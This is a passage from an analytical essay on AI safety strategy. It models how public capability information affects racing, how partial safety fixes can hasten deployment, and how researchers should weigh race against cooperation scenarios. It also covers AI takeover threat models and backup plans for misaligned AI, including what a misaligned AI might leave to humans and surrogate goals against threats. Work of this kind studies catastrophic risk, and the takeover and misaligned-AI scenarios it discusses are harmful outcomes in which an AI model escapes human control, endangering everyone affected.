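The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. A state whose performance is 0.1 higher than its rival's has a 52% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 65% chance when m is 6.

The effect of information is easiest to see when m is so large that the better performer always wins. Suppose enmity is 0.9, close to its maximum, and the leader has a capability of 1. If each state knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 1/1.9, or about 0.53, and causes a disaster about 47% of the time. If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to the gap between them divided by 0.9, up to a maximum of 1.

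| Rival's capability | Risk if each state knows only its own capability | Risk if both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 47% | 94% |
| 0.55 | 47% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 47% | 0% |

A leader that learns it is far ahead can take every precaution, but if it learns that its rival is right behind, it drops nearly all of them. Which effect is larger on average depends on m. In a simulation with the same enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is above it. They suggest that m is low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and rises as the remaining steps become clear.

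They illustrate both effects with cases from the Cold War. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States realised that the Soviet satellite programme was further along than it had thought, and made its own delayed programme a priority. In the missile race, American officials believed they were far behind and built quickly. By 1961, when they learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have slowed that race. These cases show that beliefs about a rival can change how hard a state competes, but they are weak evidence about safety, because building missiles faster is not the same as taking fewer precautions. Nobody has measured either effect among AI developers.

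If the model is right, OpenAI's offer to publish a measure of its AI systems' capability could do harm late in a race between closely matched companies. But the model describes a single contest with no agreements. In a longer contest, developers need some information about one another to tell whether a rival is keeping its promises. An inspection could provide much of that information by confirming that a company had stayed below an agreed limit, without revealing how good its AI systems were. That would carry less risk of provoking a closer race, which is another advantage of verification over joint evaluations.

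### When a fix weakens the case for restraint

Safety research can also make restraint less likely by making AI more capable or more useful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Better ways of getting AI to do what people want are valuable to companies that sell it, so they can attract money and speed up development.

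A partial fix could be worse than none. Suppose a household robot cleans well but sometimes injures a child, so nobody will buy it. Researchers then remove this fault but miss a deeper one, which gives a much more powerful successor a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The company can now sell the robot and use the income to build the successor. The robot's good record reassures customers and governments, which reduces the pressure to hold back. The company may even know about the 5% risk and accept it, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

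The argument is strongest if safety is nearly all or nothing, so that a system seems safe until it suddenly causes a catastrophe. Research that falls short then brings deployment closer without preventing the catastrophe. If failures are a matter of degree, the same research probably also makes the successor less dangerous, and that benefit may outweigh the harm of an earlier release.

Safety research has made models more useful through human feedback, and safeguards helped Anthropic release Claude Fable 5 to the public. It is much harder to show that this research has left the world in more danger, because that depends on what companies would have done without it.

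A company that cannot sell a robot because it injures children has a strong commercial reason to fix the fault itself. If outside researchers solve the problem six months earlier, the world loses up to six months in which somebody might have found the deeper fault. That loss matters, but it is much smaller than the whole 5% risk. Researchers can avoid most of it by looking for the deeper fault themselves, which the company has less commercial reason to do. If they find it, they strengthen the case for restraint, as OpenAI's researchers did when they raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra.

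This reply works less well for theoretical research that no company would do for itself. Such research adds the most to what people know about safety, but it could bring deployment forward by years if it solves the last problem keeping a dangerous system from being sold.

In either case, the fix does harm by hastening a release only if the developer would otherwise have waited. So, as with risk compensation, the danger is greatest where developers are still holding back. Even in an all-out race, though, a fix could attract money and speed up the next system.

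## If the work did little in a race, should researchers ignore races?

Even if most technical alignment projects achieve little in a race, some may achieve more than others. That difference may give researchers a reason to consider races when they choose between projects. The last step of the argument against alignment work is that they can leave races out of that choice.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, values work aimed at a scenario by multiplying the probability of the scenario by the chance that the work prevents a catastrophe there. Most projects have effects in several scenarios, and some also change how likely the scenarios are, so a general formula needs two sums:

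value = Σ (p × d) − Σ (Δp × r)

For each scenario, p is its probability and d is how many percentage points the project cuts from the risk of catastrophe. Δp is how much the project changes the scenario's probability, and r is the risk that remains in that scenario after the project. The minus sign reflects that making a dangerous scenario more likely is bad.

Suppose neither of two projects changes the chance of a race. Project X, a long piece of theory, cuts the risk by 2 percentage points if developers cooperate and by 0.1 points in a race. Project Y, a cheap improvement to training, cuts it by 1 point in both cases. A researcher who ignores races will choose X for its larger cut under cooperation. But if the chance of a race is 60%, X cuts the risk by an expected 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.86 points, and Y cuts it by 1.

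| Chance of a race | Value of X | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.62 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.48 | 1.00 |

The ranking flips when the chance of a race, q, is 1/1.9, or about 53%, which solves 2 × (1 − q) + 0.1 × q = 1.

X does almost nothing in a race, so it fits the usefulness claim. Ignoring races is still a mistake if the chance of one is above 53%, because Y is of some use in a race.

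The second sum can reverse the result. If the chance of a race is 60%, X is 0.14 percentage points behind. If the risk of catastrophe is about 7% with cooperation and 75% in a race, X would catch up by making cooperation just 0.2 percentage points more likely.

The formula also treats every prevented catastrophe as equally valuable, which may be wrong. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, separates the probability of a scenario from its "leverage", the impact someone can expect to have if the scenario happens. It argues that people have neglected one part of leverage, the expected value of the future. Suppose a world that survives a race is only half as good as one that survives under cooperation, perhaps because competition goes on shaping it. At a 60% chance of a race, X is then worth 0.83 and Y only 0.7, and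 Y doesn't overtake X until the chance of a race reaches 69%. So a person who expects races to end badly even without a takeover has some reason to give them less weight, though not zero.

### When a scenario can drop out

For any two projects, the difference in value is

(1 − q) × (difference with cooperation) + q × (difference in a race)

If both projects achieve the same amount in a race, whether large or small, the second term is zero and the researcher can ignore races. The researcher can also ignore races if the same project is better in both scenarios, or if the difference between the projects in a race is too small to outweigh the difference with cooperation. In general, a researcher can ignore a scenario if doing so does not change the ranking of the available projects.

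Cotton-Barratt's own analysis contains a harmless omission of this kind. He compares safety work aimed at human-level AI arriving within 20 years with safety work aimed at it arriving 20 to 70 years from now. He leaves out later arrival because current work probably matters less in that case. If both kinds of work would achieve about equally little then, including it would not change the comparison.

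To leave races out in the same way, researchers would have to show that no available project does much better than the others in a race. The claim that technical alignment work does little in a race doesn't show this, because it covers only technical alignment work and may be true of the average project but not the best one.

*What would we do if alignment were futile?*, an essay from before ChatGPT that its author no longer endorses, shows how taking a bad scenario seriously can lengthen the list of projects. It assumes that AGI is coming soon, that many groups are equally advanced, and that current alignment research will fail. It then proposes two responses. The first is to raise research spending from a guessed $100 million a year to $2 billion, which would let researchers do 22 years' work in 5 if progress grows with the square root of spending. The second is to delay AGI by persuading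 leading researchers not to deploy it, tightening export controls, or turning public opinion against it. Commenters doubted much of this, arguing, for instance, that export controls on hardware might push rivals towards more efficient methods and that governments rarely restrict a technology before it has done visible harm. But even a poor list of options shows that the failure of present research in a scenario is no reason to stop thinking about it.

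MIRI drew a similar conclusion from its own pessimism. Its 2024 strategy update on the EA Forum said that policy and communications would probably be a higher priority than research, which in terms of the formula is a shift from d to Δp.

A researcher whose estimate is close to the point where the ranking flips could also try to find out how likely a race is. Suppose the chance is equally likely to be 40% or 80%. At the average of 60%, Y is the better choice and is worth 1 point. A researcher who first learned which figure was right would choose X at 40% and Y at 80%, for an average of 1.12 points. The information is therefore worth 0.12 points, nearly as much as choosing Y over X at 60%, but it is of no use to someone who has already decided to ignore races.

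### Playing to your outs

Sometimes it is right to plan for an unlikely scenario and ignore the rest. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, an "out" is a card that would still let a losing player win. Suppose a player will lose next turn unless they draw one of the two outs among the 40 cards left in their deck. Defending would make the loss less lopsided, while attacking would win the game if they drew an out. The player should plan for the 5% chance of drawing an out and attack, because every move loses in the other 95% of cases.

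Jeffrey Ladish recommends this attitude to AI risk in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks AI alignment will very probably fail and had suggested that people aim to help humanity "die with dignity". Ladish finds that phrase demoralising, though he says both slogans describe the same strategy. He stresses that a player has to find an out before playing to it, and admits he knew of none. He thinks playing to outs may mean spending most of one's time looking for them, for example by searching for new alignment strategies or for policies that would calm an arms race.

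The idea of "affectable worlds" leads to similar advice. *Senses of Alignment By Default* uses the term for scenarios in which human choices make the most difference to the outcome. LessWrong's automated moderation rejected the essay, so it carries little authority, but the concept is useful. The essay ranks views about alignment from "guaranteed" to "nearly impossible". Extra effort is wasted if alignment would happen anyway. If alignment is nearly impossible, only restrictions on AI development itself would help, and these are hard to achieve. Effort therefore does the most good in between, where alignment will fail by default but can succeed with determined effort. The essay puts the probability of this case a little below 50% and argues that it should still dominate planning.

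Applied to races, this would be a good argument for premise 5 if races were hopeless. Whether they are hopeless depends on how close the outcome already is to being decided. Yudkowsky measures progress by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so doubling the odds always counts as the same amount of progress. The table shows how doubling the odds of survival changes the probability of catastrophe. The first two rows start from Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of an AI takeover.

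| Scenario | Risk before | Risk after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong international cooperation (Plan A) | 7% | 3.6% | 3.4 points |
| Almost no dedicated effort (Plan E) | 75% | 60% | 15 points |
| Near-certain catastrophe | 99% | 98% | 1 point |

Doubling the odds of a good outcome reduces risk over four times as much in Greenblatt's worst case, Plan E, as in his best, Plan A, because the risk starts at 75% under Plan E and only 7% under Plan A. A project that doubles the odds under Plan A could improve them by only about a fifth under Plan E and still reduce risk by as much. On these estimates, the same improvement in the odds makes more difference in a world with hardly any cooperation, though this would no longer be true if the risk there were 99%.

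The case for ignoring races therefore depends on being very pessimistic about them, and few people have argued for that much pessimism. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* that humanity has a "nontrivial chance" of avoiding an AI takeover even in a "minimal-dignity" future, in which the field working on the problem hardly grows. Such a future need not involve a race, but people in it handle the danger badly.

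### Comfortable assumptions

Yudkowsky is as pessimistic as anyone, yet he objects to planning for a hopeful scenario just because the others look hopeless. People who do this reason that everyone dies if their plan fails, so they may as well assume it will work. Then they run into another unpleasant fact and make another such assumption. A commenter on Ladish's essay recalls Yudkowsky saying that people can do this about once before it becomes a bad idea.

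The arithmetic supports him. Suppose a plan needs developers to cooperate, AGI to be decades away, current training methods to scale, governments to understand the evidence, and no company to defect in secret. If each condition has a 50% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is about 3%. A project that cuts the risk by 20 percentage points in that world therefore has an expected reduction of about 0.6 points, less than Project Y's. Someone who made the five assumptions one at a time, without keeping track of them, would still think the project was twenty times as good as Y.

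Treating favorable conditions as independent may understate or overstate the chance of getting them all. If cooperation makes long timelines more likely, the chance of having both is higher than the product of their separate chances. But some favorable conditions make others less likely. Governments might cooperate mainly in response to frightening failures, which would be rarer if alignment were easy. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is easy, and the chance that governments cooperate is 20% if it is easy and 60% if it is hard. The overall chance of cooperation is then 40%, but the chance of both easy alignment and cooperation is 10%, half of what multiplying 50% by 40% gives.

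Yudkowsky's further objection concerns readiness. He expects that if humanity survives, it will be because something turned out better than expected and people were in a position to use it. He doubts that this will be the particular surprise somebody assumed. People who have spent years planning for a world that never arrived will be badly placed to notice changes in the real one. A research community that had planned only for cooperation would be in this position if a race began, with no methods ready that take little time or money and nobody who knew how to work inside a careless company.

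Ladish accepts that his slogan could encourage such thinking, and he distinguishes unlikely things that are comfortable to assume from "things that have to work in order to avoid extinction". He argues that any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and that it is legitimate to work on one of them even if the others look unlikely.

That distinction is a good test for premise 5. Cooperation may be necessary for a particular project without being necessary for survival. A theorist whose work will take ten years needs cooperation for the work to matter, but humanity might still survive a race some other way. In that case, assuming cooperation is merely convenient for the theorist. But if someone believes that every race ends in catastrophe whatever anybody does, then on that view no project reduces the risk in a race, and premise 5 passes the test.

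Even if technical work did little in a race, researchers should not necessarily work as if cooperation were assured. Suppose the risk is 100% in a race and 7% with cooperation, and the chance of a race is 60%. Project X would reduce the overall risk by 0.8 percentage points and Project Y by 0.4. A project that only made cooperation one percentage point more likely would reduce it by 0.93. Someone convinced that only cooperation can save humanity therefore has reason to think a great deal about races, because preventing one is so valuable.

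Several commenters objected to Ladish's analogy. Magic players can count their outs, but nobody can do that for AI. One pointed out that if the situation may be less desperate than it looks, ordinary good play usually beats a long shot. Another imagined a hundred people pursuing different outs and getting in one another's way.

Researchers can also give bad scenarios too much attention. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a safety researcher who was fairly sure that alignment would be solved by default. Whenever he told people so, they replied that he should keep working because of the 1% chance that he was wrong. The author concedes that 1% of an enormous stake is still enormous, but thinks people should notice when their top priority has arguably become a hundred times less important. The author also worries that people who concentrate on the most doomed worlds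 feel drawn to drastic plans, such as a single AGI project that wins the race and gets everything right, and would prefer a "spread of bets across different possible worlds".

### Research that can wait

Cotton-Barratt's main argument gives a reason to doubt the earlier examples' assumption that near-term work achieves most when developers cooperate. Cooperation gives other people extra years to do the research, so work done now adds only a little to a very large total.

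He starts from the fact that nobody knows how hard the problem is, since it might take a hundred researcher-years or a hundred thousand. He argues that when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, the chance of success grows roughly with the logarithm of the work done. Going from 10 units of work to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200. The benefit of one extra unit is proportional to 1 divided by the total, so it is ten times as large when the total is 10 as when it is 100.

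In 2015, Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median view was that AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive within 20 years as in the following 50. But the problem would receive ten times as much work in total if AI came late, and present-day work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early scenario as to the late one. Multiplying 0.22 by 10 and 1.5 gives 3.3, so an extra unit of work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable as one on the late scenario, although the early scenario was much less likely.

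A second version of his model reverses this result. It assumes that work done now attracts people to the field, who then attract others, so the contribution keeps growing for as long as there is time. With the median estimates, this makes work on the late scenario about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early one. Cotton-Barratt expects the true value to be between the results of the two versions. The individual estimates also varied enormously. In the first version, combining all the lowest figures makes early-scenario work about an eighth as valuable as late-scenario work, while combining all the highest makes it 153 times as valuable. He also warns that the assumption of logarithmic returns strongly affects the results.

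The same reasoning applies whether scenarios differ in when AI arrives or in how much cooperation there is. The table below uses lead times based on Greenblatt's plans and assumes the field has already done the equivalent of two years' work. The chances that developers use the results are invented. The last column divides the chance of use by the total work done, scaled so that Plan A equals 1.

| Plan | Research time still to come | Chance that developers use the work | Value of one extra unit of work now |
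|---|---|---|---|
| A: strong international cooperation | 10 years | 100% | 1.0 |
| B: a determined US government | 2 years | 90% | 2.7 |
| C: one company's lead | 6 months | 60% | 2.9 |
| D: a small team in an indifferent company | Almost none | 10% | 0.6 |

Near-term work is most valuable between Plan A and Plan D, where developers care enough to use it but don't have time to produce it themselves. Under Plan A, they could do it later. Under Plan D, it mostly goes to waste because it has only a 10% chance of being used, though a 17% chance would make it as valuable as under Plan A. To decide what to work on, a researcher would still have to multiply the work's value under each plan by that plan's probability.

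These figures would change if AI systems did most of the later research. If six months of automated research under Plan C were worth ten years of ordinary research, an extra unit of work now would be worth 0.6 under that plan instead of 2.9. *Which questions can't we punt* considers which strategic questions about AI people can safely leave until AI systems can help with them. Its author suggests that anyone who works on a question in case that help never comes should say so and plan specifically for those worlds, since the right work may be different there. The author thinks worlds without timely help look significantly worse, but leaves open whether people can do more good in them. People may also be able to change which kind of world they end up in, for instance by making sure the help arrives in time.

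The best near-term work also depends on the scenario. If researchers have decades, Cotton-Barratt favours building up the field, for example by encouraging people to pursue careers in AI safety. If they have little time, he favours attacking the problem directly and making assumptions about what kind of AI will arrive, so that they solve at least some cases. By the same reasoning, a researcher who expects developers to agree on a long pause should train students.

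### One researcher and a whole field

Whether a researcher should ignore races depends on which projects are available to them. For example, a mathematician might be choosing between two theoretical projects, neither of which would produce anything usable in a race. Races don't affect that choice, so the mathematician should pick whichever project is better if AI development is cooperative.

The mathematician could retrain to work on Project Y. If retraining takes one year of a ten-year career, and the mathematician then does Y as well as anyone, switching is worth 0.9 points. At a 60% chance of a race, that is slightly more than the 0.86 points for staying with X. If the mathematician would be only three quarters as good at Y, switching is worth less than 0.7 points, and staying is better. A specialist's skills can therefore justify ignoring races, even though the field as a whole should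 not ignore them.

A funder with the same beliefs can pay other people to do the work that the mathematician cannot. It also faces diminishing returns. If those returns are logarithmic, the best split gives each kind of work a share proportional to the probability of its scenario multiplied by how effective the work is there. Suppose the chance of a race is 60%, and money spent on race-proof work is a tenth as effective as money spent on work for cooperative worlds. Work for cooperative worlds then has a weight of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, and race-proof work has a weight of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so race-proof work should get 0.06/0.46, or about 13% of the money.

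That share applies to all spending in the field, and no single funder controls all of it. If others already spend $98 million on work for cooperative worlds and $2 million on race-proof work, a new funder with $10 million should put all of it into race-proof work, even if they agree that such work is ten times less effective. Race-proof work would then receive $12 million out of $110 million, still short of 13%.

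Diminishing returns are the only reason to divide the money between kinds of work here. A funder that only wants to lower the chance of catastrophe gains nothing from steadier results, unlike an investor who spreads bets to avoid ruin. If the tenth grant for one kind of work did as much good as the first, the funder should give everything to the best kind.

*Timing of existential risk mitigation* also recommends spreading resources across different time frames, because work that reduces a risk in the next decade may be useless against the same risk later. *Senses of Alignment By Default* divides its portfolio into core investments, for worlds where our actions can most affect the outcome, and hedges, such as monitoring computing power, for more hostile worlds. It adds that policies should at least do no harm if the world is friendlier than expected.

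If Shlegeris is right that the field plans optimistically, work that would still help in a race is neglected, though nobody seems to have measured this. The reason may simply be that research for a responsible developer with plenty of time is more pleasant to do. Cotton-Barratt suggests that too few people might prepare for unlikely scenarios because they dislike looking foolish. If someone spends twenty years preparing for something that had a 1% chance, it will probably not happen, and in hindsight the chance may look like zero. That would not explain a neglect of races, which are much more likely than that.

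### Preparing for failure

Some projects, such as backup plans for misaligned AI, are valuable mainly in the scenarios that researchers would ignore under premise 5. People working on these plans hope that alignment succeeds, but they ask which misaligned systems would be least bad if it fails, and whether developers could make those systems more likely.

An AI that wanted all the resources in the universe could leave people the Earth while giving up almost nothing, so even a slight concern for what humans want might save them. An AI that values each additional resource less than the last has less reason to seize everything and may accept a deal. Spite, a desire to frustrate what others want, would be especially dangerous. It might plausibly develop in systems that developers train only on zero-sum games.

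Properties like these could be easier to instil than full alignment, but there is little evidence for this. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, a small amount of synthetic text changed how small models said they would act, but a backup plan has to work after people have lost control, in situations that no training can reproduce. Somebody also has to adopt it, so, like any other method meant for a careless company, it must take little effort to use.

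Backup plans do not prevent a takeover, so they have value only if researchers also count how bad the takeover is. With a 60% chance of a race, Greenblatt's highest and lowest estimates of the risk give an overall chance of takeover of about 48%. If a backup plan has a 5% chance of working, and would leave people with a future a fifth as good as one without a takeover, it is worth as much as cutting the risk by about 0.5 percentage points, or half the value of Project Y. A researcher who ignored races would value the plan at 0.07 points and probably never start work on it.

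Worst-case safety research tries to prevent outcomes worse than extinction, such as AI systems causing suffering on a vast scale to carry out a threat. One proposal is to give an AI a surrogate goal, an extra aim that does not normally affect what it does. Anyone who wants to threaten the AI would then threaten the surrogate instead of what its users care about. If negotiations failed and the threat were carried out, the damage would fall on something that does not matter. For this to work, the AI has to care about the surrogate sincerely enough that others believe it, and keep caring when it modifies itself or designs a successor.

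Shaping a system that nobody knows how to align can also backfire. A commenter on *What would we do if alignment were futile?* suggested designing the best possible unaligned AGI, one that would at least explore the universe in an interesting way and enjoy it. Another commenter advised against this because, if people don't know how to control what an AI wants, trying to make it capable of joy could also make it capable of suffering. That commenter thought it would be safer to avoid conscious states altogether.
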